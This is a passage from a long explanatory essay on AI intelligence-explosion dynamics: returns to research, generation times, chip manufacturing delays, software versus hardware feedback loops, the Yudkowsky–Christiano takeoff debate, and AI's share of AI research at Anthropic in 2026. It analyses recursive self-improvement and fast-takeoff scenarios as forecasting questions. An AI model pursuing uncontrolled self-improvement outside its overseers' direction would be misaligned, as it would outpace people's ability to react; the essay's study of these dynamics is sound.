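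Davidson and colleagues give the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, which is fair given such weak evidence. They also argue that the *r* values of different loops add up, because better software and better chips both increase the amount of research that AI can do. An *r* of 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chip technology would each be too low for acceleration alone, but together they make 1.3, which is enough. They raise the chance of acceleration to about 75% for the two loops combined, and to about 90% if robots could also build the chip factories. They don't treat the loops as independent, since anything that made extra intelligence less useful for research would weaken all of them.

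### How the length of a round limits growth

Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons appeared late, when the remains of split atoms broke down further, and the reactor needed them to keep *k* above 1. If it had reached the same *k* with immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The reaction grew because *k* was above 1, but its speed at that *k* depended on the time between one generation of neutrons and the next.

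Most mathematical models of an intelligence explosion leave out this delay and treat every small gain as feeding back immediately. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord instead models improvement in separate rounds. Each round has a generation time, the time from one improved system to the next. Ord asks when growth would be singular, meaning that performance passes every finite level before a fixed date, as it does before month 36 in the thought experiment.

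If every round takes at least a month, growth can't be singular, because at most 12 rounds fit into a year and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose performance starts at 2 and squares every month. It rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after five months it is above four billion. This is much faster than exponential growth, but performance is still finite on every date.

Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the total gain grows without limit. For example, generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on take two months in total, so growth would be singular if each generation added the same small amount to performance. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on also shrink toward zero, but their total time grows without limit, so growth would not be singular however large the gain per generation.

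In the simple model, with an *r* of 1.3 and a first doubling of 12 months, all the later doublings would fit into less than seven years, but only if they eventually took days, then seconds, then less. Ord considers that very unlikely. A new method of printing circuits may take decades to develop, and a better way to train a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but loops that fast change only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements.

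Developers could shorten some of the slower loops. In an example from Eth and Davidson, a company that becomes 30 times more efficient at training could train its next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make that model larger. Repeating this would make each generation arrive sooner than the last. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum.

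A minimum doubling time would stop the acceleration but preserve the speed already gained. Suppose that in the thought experiment no doubling can take less than three months, which is still far less time than real factories need. The first three doublings still take 31.5 months, and every later one takes three. A thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, then takes 52.5 months, compared with 36 without the minimum and 180 if the engineers never sped up.

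Ord expects something like exponential progress at human speed, then acceleration while AI shortens the rounds, then exponential progress at machine speed, and finally a levelling off. He also notes that hardly anyone in the field expects performance to become infinite, and that a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would fit a decade of progress into each year. His result is therefore a strong objection to literal singularities, but only a weak one to the claim that progress could become very fast.

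Measurements from a few rounds of improvement can't show whether growth is singular, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later stage. If AI performance grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and continued in that pattern, it would never reach a singularity, though many people would predict one from those three months. Similarly, an estimate of *r* from past decades is some evidence about the next few doublings but very little about the twentieth.

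### Why most feedback loops fade

AI Impacts' objection that positive feedback loops are common but rarely dominate anything fits this model well. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that teachers train other teachers. Companies also spend the profits from research on more research. Neither process has run away, because a slightly better teacher makes the next teacher only a little better. In most loops, *k* is presumably far below 1. In others, it starts above 1 and then falls. Smartphone sales, for example, grew explosively until the market filled up in about 2015.

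There is at least one large exception. Davidson and colleagues point to the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million at the start of the common era. The next doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land and had more ideas about how to farm it. This feedback loop sped up growth for two thousand years and transformed the planet, although growth has slowed since the last of those doublings.

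Such cases are rare, which is a good reason to doubt a new feedback loop that nobody has measured. AI Impacts would take the argument for an intelligence explosion more seriously if quantitative models, based on current relationships, implied very fast growth. The figures for chips partly meet this condition. With an *r* of 4 or 5, *k* would be well above 1 if AI did the research, but we can't tell from the figures how long each round would take. The software estimates are too uncertain to be strong evidence either way.

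Yudkowsky replies that the older loops may be a poor guide, because none of them improved the human brains that did the research. An AI system could use its gains to enlarge its model, think faster and improve its own algorithms. This is a good reason to expect a higher *f* than in earlier loops, but *k* still might not exceed 1, because *r* might be low for the improvements that remain.

Hanson distrusts this way of reasoning. He prefers to extend measured trends, and he warns against inventing new abstractions for distant events before testing them on familiar ones. Yudkowsky replies with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a steady trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but when the central bank tried to exploit it, people changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky argues that the trend in chip speed similarly comes from a period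 when all the researchers thought at human speed, so it may not hold if the researchers change.

Yudkowsky once put this to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending such trends far into the future. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the trend might continue because chips would become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. That would require a large coincidence. In Bloom's data, the research needed for each doubling has been rising by about 16%, and it would have to start rising by 100% from the moment AI took over the research.

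## How long does one round of hardware improvement take?

A new AI chip usually takes two to four years to go from first ideas to a data centre, often including a year or more after engineers finish the design. Faster reasoning could greatly shorten the design work, but it would shorten manufacturing much less.

### The calendar of a chip

After tape-out, the factory makes a set of masks, which work like stencils for printing the circuit. It then builds the chips on a disc of silicon, one layer at a time, by coating the disc, shining light through a mask and etching away the unwanted material. An advanced chip goes through hundreds of these steps, and the factory has to finish each layer before it starts the next. With more machines, a factory can therefore make more chips, but it can't finish any single chip much sooner.

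The first samples go back to the engineers, who test them and write the software that runs them. If they find a serious fault, they may have to order new masks and wait for another set of samples. Otherwise the factory starts volume production. A packaging plant mounts each working chip next to stacks of fast memory, and technicians install the finished boards in a building with enough power and cooling.

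The lengths in this table are rough, and they vary a lot between companies.

| Stage | Typical length | What mostly limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 9 months to 3 years | Thinking and simulation |
| First samples | 3 to 5 months | Factory steps |
| Testing and corrections | 2 to 6 months, more after a serious fault | Thinking and laboratory work |
| Volume production and packaging | 4 to 8 months | Factories and memory supply |
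| Installation | Weeks to months | Buildings and power |

The low figure, nine months, is OpenAI's for Jalapeño. At the high end, Google sent its sixth-generation TPU, Trillium, for manufacture in October 2022 and opened it to all cloud customers 26 months later, in December 2024. Google may well have used the chip for its own work before then.

Sources disagree about when Google planned to release its eighth generation of TPUs. Google announced two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for running them. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026) and the analysis firm NAND Research give late 2027 as the target for both. But Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, wrote in the company's announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, that both would be "generally available later this year", meaning 2026. Given his role, that statement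 should settle what Google planned.

The Next Web also seems to have the previous generation's date wrong. It reports that Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, became generally available in April 2026, but Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2025), in *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs*, wrote on November 6, 2025 that it would be available "in the coming weeks". Google first showed Ironwood at its conference in April 2025, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*. Ironwood therefore took at least seven months to go from announcement to general availability. A similar wait would bring the eighth generation to customers around the end of 2026.

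Google hadn't made any of its eighth-generation systems generally available by mid-November. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists Ironwood as generally available and every eighth-generation system as "Coming soon". Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* gave the same status on November 12.

The design of these chips is much older than their announcement. Vahdat writes that Google foresaw the growing demand for running models "several years ago" and planned for it. A faster designer could start later and would have to guess less about future demand.

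A company can sometimes avoid most of the development time by reusing existing chips. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two additions to the eighth generation, neither of which needed a new main chip. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package, and the 8tx combines the 8t chip with a different CPU and network. Tom's Hardware quotes a claim that this modular approach can deliver specialised systems "in a matter of months rather than years". A general reasoner that wanted better hardware quickly might look for combinations like these before designing a new circuit.

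### Memory and power

Once a design is finished, Google still needs the parts to build the chip. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) treats the supply of this memory as the bottleneck for AI hardware. A TPU 8t uses eight stacks, each 12 chips high. Packaging is also scarce. According to The Next Web, MediaTek, which helps Google design the TPU 8i, has reportedly asked the manufacturer TSMC for seven times as much advanced packaging capacity.

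Once the chips are made, they need electricity. Vahdat calls power "a binding constraint" in today's data centres. Chirag Dekate, an analyst at Gartner, told TechTarget (*New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency*) that the United States and Europe in particular are short of energy.

Better design can get around some of these shortages. Google says its eighth-generation chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood, so a data centre with a fixed power supply could do up to twice as much work by replacing Ironwood chips with them. Larry Carvalho, a consultant, told TechTarget that a company whose chips use memory well depends less on the supply chain. But the improved chips still have to be manufactured first.

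### What a fixed delay does to the feedback loop

The thought experiment about chip engineers who run on their own chips left out manufacturing. Suppose each round doubles chip speed, and the first round takes 12 months of thinking and 6 months of manufacturing. The thinking time then halves each round, because the engineers run on the new chips, but manufacturing always takes 6 months.

| Round | Thinking (months) | Manufacturing (months) | Whole round | Total so far |
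|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 39 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 46.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 6 | 6.02 | 84 |

The rounds get shorter but never fall below 6 months. Progress accelerates from about a 1.6-fold gain per year to nearly fourfold, then stays exponential at the faster rate. Ten doublings take 7 years instead of 15, and would take just under two without the manufacturing delay. Ord's result implies that the delay also rules out infinite growth by a fixed date.

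Even if design took no time, the speed-up could be no larger than the length of the first round divided by the part that can't shrink. Here that limit is 18/6, or 3. If manufacturing and installation took 24 months, closer to what happened with Trillium, the limit would be 36/24, or 1.5.

The calculation assumes that designers wait for each chip before they start on the next. In practice, companies overlap their projects, which is how Google could announce new TPUs in both April 2025 and April 2026 although each takes years to develop. Overlapping brings new chips out more often, but it doesn't speed up the feedback, because engineers finish designing the next chip before they can use the last one.

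A more important assumption is that each round gives exactly one doubling. After four rounds the designers think 16 times as fast as at the start, so while they wait 6 months for the factory they can do what would have taken 96 months at their original speed. That is enough for eight more doublings. If they could put all eight into the next chip, it would be 256 times as fast as the last, and growth would be much faster than exponential despite the fixed delay.

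Designers seem unlikely to get eight doublings from one round of manufacturing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that chips can improve only about a hundredfold before engineers have to replace today's basic technology, and eight doublings would be a 256-fold gain. The designers would also have to rely on simulations for all eight doublings, without testing any of them in silicon. A fast thinker could probably get more than one doubling from each round of manufacturing, but not for many rounds.

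### New chips join old ones

A better chip doesn't improve the chips that a company already owns. Suppose a company has 100 chips and buys 20 new ones that are twice as fast. Its total computing power rises by 40%, but half of that gain comes from having more chips. The average speed per chip rises by only 17%.

Google's supply grew in a similar way. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom increased its TPU shipments by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Since 2/1.65 is 1.21, the average chip shipped was about 21% more powerful than in the quarter before. Most of the doubling came from shipping more chips.

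When a company buys chips this quickly, though, older ones soon become a minority of its supply. The Next Web reports that Google is projected to ship 4.3 million TPUs in 2026 and 10 million in 2027. Chips from 2027 would then make up about 70% of the two years' output.

The worldwide figures show fast growth but no acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The estimate, from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, is based on the computing power of the AI chips sold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

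Luke Emberson's earlier estimate in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* looks higher, at 3.3-fold growth a year. But Emberson measured total available capacity rather than each quarter's additions, and started in 2022, so the figure includes the surge of 2023.

Counting operations may also understate how much more useful the hardware has become. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li estimated that the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Anyone looking for a break in the trend would therefore need to choose a measure in advance, because different measures can give quite different growth rates for the same year.

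The largest data centres have grown even faster than total sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the record for power has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Record computing capacity has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year relative to record power, presumably because chips became more efficient. The rest of the growth came from building larger sites.

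### Three feedback loops

Designing better chips and building more chips both add computing power, but they take different kinds of work. Forethought therefore splits the hardware loop in two and compares each part with the software loop.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, training data, and methods for using finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the kind of research that companies such as Nvidia and TSMC do, so that existing factories can make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine raw materials and build more factories and chips.

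| Loop | Main delay | Possible gain in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make chips | About 10^6 |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 10^5, using energy captured on Earth |

Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If a new algorithm lets developers train the same model with half the computation, it doubles their effective computing power.

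The limits are very rough estimates. For software, Forethought guesses that training the first AI as good as the best human experts would take 10^29 operations. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24, so matching human efficiency would cut the operations needed by a factor of 10^5. Forethought then guesses that software could become 10^7 times as efficient as the brain. Nobody has built software anywhere near that efficient, so the second factor deserves much less confidence than the first.

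The limit for chip technology is better grounded in physics. Beyond the hundredfold gain left in today's kind of chip, completely different technology might add another factor of 10,000 before it approached Landauer's limit, the least energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Energy limits chip production, and capturing all the sun's output from space would raise that limit by another factor of 10^9.

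Even the smaller limits leave a lot of room for improvement. A factor of 10^6 is about 20 doublings, which would take another 40 years at one doubling every two years. The delays affect the first few years much more than the limits do.

Forethought expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order the table lists them. AI companies can record their own programmers at work and use the data for training. Chip researchers mostly work outside these companies, often pass on their skills from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Running a factory without people would also require much better robots.

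### Why start with software?

The model in the TPU story concluded that its chip was the bottleneck and designed a new one. Given these delays, a new chip would be an odd place to start. A change to a kernel takes effect within days and works on every chip the company already owns of the type the kernel was written for. AlphaEvolve, for example, shortened Gemini's training by about 1% by improving a kernel.

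Small software gains add up quickly. If a system found a 3% improvement every month, it would be twice as efficient after two years. A chip twice as fast that arrived after two years would give the same total improvement, but the software gains would have been helping with research since the first month.

Forethought expects anyone trying to speed up AI progress to start with software, especially changes that don't require training a new model. As those run out, they would move on to chip designs that existing factories can already make, and they would also look for ways to shorten the delays themselves.

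There is still a good argument for starting on the chip early, because it takes so long and each month of delay in starting delays its arrival by a month. A system that could run thousands of copies of itself could have some of them design the next TPU while the others rewrote kernels. The gains from software and hardware multiply, so a twofold gain from each would make the system four times as efficient.

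### Would fixed computing power hold software back?

A software loop can avoid the wait for new chips to be made only if researchers can keep making progress with the chips they have. They need chips for experiments, and faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Suppose a project takes three months of thinking and one month of running experiments. With infinitely fast thinkers, it would still take a month, so research would go only four times as fast.

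Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. The disagreement is about whether this holds for the important experiments. Some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. If researchers must test their ideas on models as large as the best current ones, and companies use each gain in efficiency to build larger models, the computing power needed for each experiment will never fall.

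Whether software progress accelerates can depend on whether better software increases the number of experiments as well as the amount of thinking. For example, Epoch AI's central estimate of *r* for computer vision is 1.4. Suppose that thinking makes up 60% of the input to software research and experiments make up 40%. (The 60% is only illustrative, since Davidson and colleagues assumed it for hardware research.) If better software doubles both inputs, *r* stays at 1.4 and progress accelerates. If it doubles only the thinking, the effective value is 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.84, and progress slows down.

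The 2025 estimates don't settle the matter, since Eth and Davidson's range for *r* includes both outcomes. In one intermediate scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and faster growth resumes only later with help from hardware.

Epoch AI's 2026 work also addresses how many AI researchers the chips could run. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on the best current models. A tiny fraction of those agents would outnumber today's human AI researchers. With thinking so plentiful, experiments would be more likely to limit progress. But Jaime Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Chips that serve customers are unavailable for research, so companies may have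 less computing power for experiments than the totals suggest.

The amount of computing power also won't stay fixed in practice. If it keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, a company whose software research stalled for lack of experiments could run many more a year later. Software progress would then depend on the pace of hardware. The argument for a software-only loop is still worth taking seriously, but nobody has good evidence on how much large experiments matter. If they matter a lot, software progress could easily slow down instead of accelerating.

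### Could AI speed up the factories?

The 6 months of manufacturing time in the calculation above could also fall. AI could schedule a factory's machines better, find the causes of faulty chips sooner or design factories that take less time to build. If each round cut the manufacturing time by 10% as well as halving the thinking time, ten doublings would take a little over five years instead of seven.

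So far the best support for this comes from data centres rather than chip factories. Epoch AI's records show that the Colossus 1 site grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 200,000 between September 2024 and February 2025. People did this without AI designers in charge, mostly by spending a lot of money and working quickly. This suggests that a determined builder can cut a lot of time from an ordinary construction schedule.

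Some of the work inside chip factories also depends on thinking. In an early example, AlphaEvolve sped up Substrate's lithography simulations, though this is still far from speeding up a factory. Engineers learn whether a machine that prints circuits is precise enough by building it and trying it.

Forethought's argument for chip production is simpler. If robots can build every part of a chip factory, including more robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as much. Forethought gives this loop about an 80% chance of accelerating by itself, a higher chance than it gives the other two. But robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI, and new chip factories take years to build, so this loop would take the longest to start.

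## Would general reasoning produce a sudden jump?

A general reasoner could make AI chips improve much faster, but it is unlikely to produce a single chip far ahead of the trend. AI has caused sudden jumps in other fields. During a wave of AI results in 2026, more of the leading open problems in mathematics were solved in six months than from 1992 to 2025. Whether chips could see a similar jump depends largely on whether chip design resembles mathematics.

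### How big a jump would a TPU need?

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, using measures that people naturally track and want to improve. It left out measures that start from zero. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is technically infinitely many years of progress but is unimportant. On the remaining measures, jumps worth more than about ten years of past progress seem to be rare. When AI Impacts reported its count, it had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished its investigation.

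AI Impacts also explains why an excellent new product usually causes no jump. Easy copying spreads an improvement quickly but doesn't make it any larger. For example, a company can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers at once, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

To apply this measure to TPUs, we need their past trend. A 2026 paper on five generations of TPUs puts the growth in peak performance per node at about 100-fold in eight years. That is a tenfold gain every four years, so

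years of progress = 4 × log₁₀(gain)

By this formula, a tenfold gain is equivalent to four years, a 316-fold gain to ten years, and a 1% gain to about six days. The table compares this with two other measures, based on the chip and pod speeds from the Stanford slides, which also cover about eight years.

| Peak speed of | Growth in eight years | Gain worth ten years | Value of a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
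| One node | 100-fold | 316-fold | 6 days |
| One chip, 16-bit numbers | 50-fold | 133-fold | 7 days |
| One pod | 1,800-fold | about 11,700-fold | 4 days |

The conversions are rough, because the answer depends so much on the choice of measure, and all three measures are peak speeds.

Still, the gains language models have made in real circuits are tiny on any of these measures. If the 14% improvement in one block of AMD's GPU applied to a whole TPU, it would equal less than three months of progress. Frostbite's 4.59-fold advantage comes from tests of a CPU that has not been manufactured, but an AI chip with the same gain would be only about two years and eight months ahead. Google's planned Frozen v2 might be two or three times as efficient as the ordinary TPUs of its year, which would put it one to two years ahead if efficiency follows the same trend.

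There may not be enough room for a ten-year jump. Forethought thinks today's basic technology still allows a hundredfold gain, which equals eight years by the formula, so even a perfect designer that found all of it at once would fall short. Going further would take a different kind of technology, which factories would first have to learn to make.

Slow factories could make the steps between chips larger, though, because designers who think faster can fit more improvements into the next chip while they wait. Outsiders would then see an unusually large step, even though the designers had improved steadily.

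### Slightly worse systems come first

Christiano gives the best-known argument against a sudden jump. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says that before any AI is great at self-improvement, some AI will be mediocre at it. An AI that speeds up AI research slightly should come before one that speeds it up significantly, which should come before one that speeds it up radically. Each system helps build the next, so progress accelerates, but no system is far ahead of the one before.

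Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be dramatic. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he expects it to double within four years at some point before it first doubles within one. He gives about a one in three chance to a fast takeoff, in which the four-year doubling doesn't come first.

Gleave told AI Impacts that developers who train an impressive system will probably have already trained others that were almost as capable. He also thought a sudden large increase in available computing power was unlikely, unless funding for AI collapsed for years while chips kept improving. When funding returned, researchers would have a lot of unused computing power to draw on, and progress might jump.

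This argument applies well to the TPU story. Google would have strong reason to use the fairly good TPU that the previous model could design. Chip development also takes long enough for several generations of models to work on the same design, so the last model would improve a design that earlier models had already improved.

Christiano's explanation of past jumps supports the same conclusion. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano thinks this happened because too few people had worked on the problem to fill in the intermediate steps. AI chips are the opposite case, because a company that found a way to make them twice as good would have customers waiting.

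### What if the step before is useless?

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021. Yudkowsky agrees that people can always find a precursor when they look back, but he denies that it must arrive much earlier or be nearly as useful. A pile of uranium that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first nuclear reactor that could. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed. By Yudkowsky's account, AlphaGo used few new techniques and still broke the trend.

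Yudkowsky answers the argument about mediocre self-improvement by using the reactor again: a reaction in which each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001. He also thinks the mediocre stage could be short. People took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building AI, which is almost no time on the scale of evolution. He puts the equivalent period in AI development at "a month", or possibly an hour.

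The reactor comparison is weaker than it looks because it depends on there being many rounds of feedback. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 1.001 new ones on average, there are about 22 million after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 0.999, there are none left. But after 40 generations, the two reactions have about 1,041 and 961 neutrons. Neutrons go through 40 generations in a moment, while AI models that take three months to train would need ten years. So feedback that only just passed the threshold would make almost no visible difference to AI for a long time. For a sudden change, feedback would have to rise far above the threshold within a few rounds, or the rounds would have to become much shorter.

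Astral Codex Ten makes a different objection, that an AI keeps its improvements, whereas neutrons disappear, so it can always add another if it has enough time. The key question is whether *r*, the returns to research, is high enough for each improvement to come sooner than the last. The blog also expresses doubt that AI must do all of AI research before it becomes useful, since interns in some laboratories do much of the work and still need a brilliant professor for the rest.

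Yudkowsky's better argument is that AI's ability can grow smoothly while its effects grow suddenly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. It merits a paper in a minor journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. Christiano replied that he would predict smooth progress in the effects too if Yudkowsky named measurable ones, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does.

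### What the self-improvement argument was for

Nate Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, he and Bensinger say that critics have misunderstood the purpose of the argument about recursive self-improvement. Around 2008, many people thought that AI could never far surpass human beings, or that growth would carry on as usual if it did. The argument gave a simple reason to expect otherwise, but it didn't imply that rewriting itself would be the first remarkable thing an AI did.

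Soares and Bensinger also admit that deep learning surprised them. They had thought people might need to understand intelligence before they could build it, in which case the result would probably be small, tidy and easy for the AI to improve. Instead, people built huge networks that nobody understands well. Such a system might do extraordinary things before it could improve its own design, although Soares still thinks an early boost from self-improvement is quite possible. One reader disputes this history, saying that around 2006 MIRI, under its earlier name, was itself planning to build a self-improving AI.

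The essay is mostly about how far AI could surpass people, which is a separate question from how suddenly it would do so. If anything, the essay weakens the case for a jump through self-improvement, because a messy system is harder to redesign than a tidy one.

Christiano replied to Soares that improving AI is just one of the jobs people do. AI should therefore overtake people in this job at roughly the same time as in other difficult jobs, and should take over some parts before others. He expected research to accelerate over several years, with feedback passing the threshold long before progress became dramatic, so nobody would notice the crossing. He also expected a single innovation to cut the computing power needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, but not 100. Soares replied that his belief in thresholds came mainly from the gap between humans and chimpanzees,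 and that self-improvement might not be the threshold that matters.

### How long has AI been mediocre at AI research?

The past two years suggest that the mediocre stage lasts longer than a month. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. AI has therefore helped substantially with AI research for many months, and no explosion has followed so far.

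But the stage may not last for many more years. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, against less than 1% in February. Suppose that the work Claude leads takes no time at all, and that people do the rest at their old speed. The whole then goes 1/(1 − share) times as fast:

- At a share of 1%, research goes 1.01 times as fast.
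- At 26%, it goes 1.35 times as fast.
- At 50%, it goes twice as fast.
- At 90%, it goes ten times as fast.

Most of the speed-up therefore comes late, even if the share of work that Claude leads rises smoothly. That share went from about 1% in February to 26% in August, which means the odds that Claude rather than a person leads a piece of work rose 35-fold. If the odds kept rising at that rate, Claude's share would go from 50% to 90% in less than four months, and research would become five times as fast.

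Two measurements are a poor basis for a forecast, and experiments would still take time even if thinking didn't, so a tenfold speed-up is unlikely to come that easily. Still, the calculation shows how progress could follow the smooth path Christiano expects and feel almost as sudden as Yudkowsky expected. The important part of the change could take months, which is much longer than an hour but less time than most institutions need to react.

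Scores on reasoning tests can rise just as quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. People could solve every environment in the test, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. We can't express this rise in years of past progress, because there was hardly any earlier progress on the test to compare it with. The designers of a new test also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, which makes the first scores low. AI Impacts excludes measures that start at zero for a similar reason.

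The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has a longer history as a measure, and it looks much smoother. Anthropic's essay reports that in March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks. Task length used to double about every seven months and has recently doubled about every four, so progress has accelerated without a visible jump.

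### Mathematics did jump

Over the same period, mathematics changed abruptly. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of 100 leading open problems as solved in six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier average was fewer than one a year, so the rate in those six months was more than 60 times as high.

A discontinuity has to come from a single advance, and the six months contained many. But one release probably qualifies by itself. On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results by one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these include solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems on a list ranked by AI. If the release had solved the same proportion of djbinder's 100 problems, it would have solved 18, or about 19 years of progress at the earlier rate.

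AI Impacts wrote years earlier that it would consider jumps around the development of AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already worked hard to improve. Mathematicians have worked on many of these problems for decades, and on some for more than a century. The 2026 results meet the condition, so the old base rate is now too low for AI.

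The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous of the problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. (Many of them don't update their forecasts often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier.)

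The proof did have a precursor. Alpöge's account begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6 and ends with a more general version of the hypothesis on November 16. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that already worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then did much of the rest. In hindsight, the results form a continuous path, but it took less than six weeks, and the forecasters did not see where it was leading. This closely matches what Yudkowsky had said about precursors.

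### Why mathematics, and why so suddenly?

One reason is that computers can check proofs. In training, a model can attempt a problem thousands of times and learn from the attempts that succeed, without waiting for an experiment or a person's judgment. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI.

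Quick checks explain why AI became good at mathematics, but not why the solutions arrived so close together. That is probably due in large part to how people count progress in mathematics. A problem counts as solved only when the proof is complete, so a model can improve for years without raising the count. Open problems are also the ones that everyone who tried has failed to solve, and many are presumably only slightly too hard for people. When a model's ability rises past that level, it can solve many of them at about the same time.

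The final improvement may also have made the models' existing abilities useful. AI Impacts calls this possibility uneven skills. A system can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of the job, and by then it may be far better than people at some parts. Language models' knowledge covered more branches of mathematics than any person's long before the models could complete a long argument without a mistake. When they learned to do that, their broad knowledge suddenly became useful.

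OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and it solved 372, or roughly 9%. The solutions were also cheap, with an average cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly between $100 and $1,000. At that price, a company can try every well-known problem at once instead of choosing a few. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single case, so most were not lucky finds.

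### Does chip design share the causes?

Chip design shares some of these causes, but in different parts of the work. Rewriting circuits is the part most like mathematics, because programs can check the result, much as Lean checks a proof, and it is easy to try again. But the gains are small, because a multiplier that experts have already optimised can only become somewhat smaller, whereas an unsolved mathematical problem can suddenly be solved.

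| Work | Can a computer check it quickly? | Does partial success count? | Room for one large gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Rarely | Large |
| Rewriting a circuit | Usually | Yes | Small |
| Choosing a chip's architecture | Only in part | Yes | Moderate |
| Improving how AI models learn | Partly, in small experiments | Yes | Unknown |

The choice of architecture offers larger gains but is much harder to check, because its value depends on future neural networks and on how many working chips the factory gets from each disc of silicon.

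Companies can also sell partial progress in chip design. A company that finds only part of a great idea can still release a chip that is 10% better. Companies have been making such gains for decades, so few remain that are both large and easy. Engineers can supply the skills a model lacks, so the model's strengths become useful as soon as they appear. Mathematics had no comparable way to use a model that was nearly good enough to solve its hardest problems.

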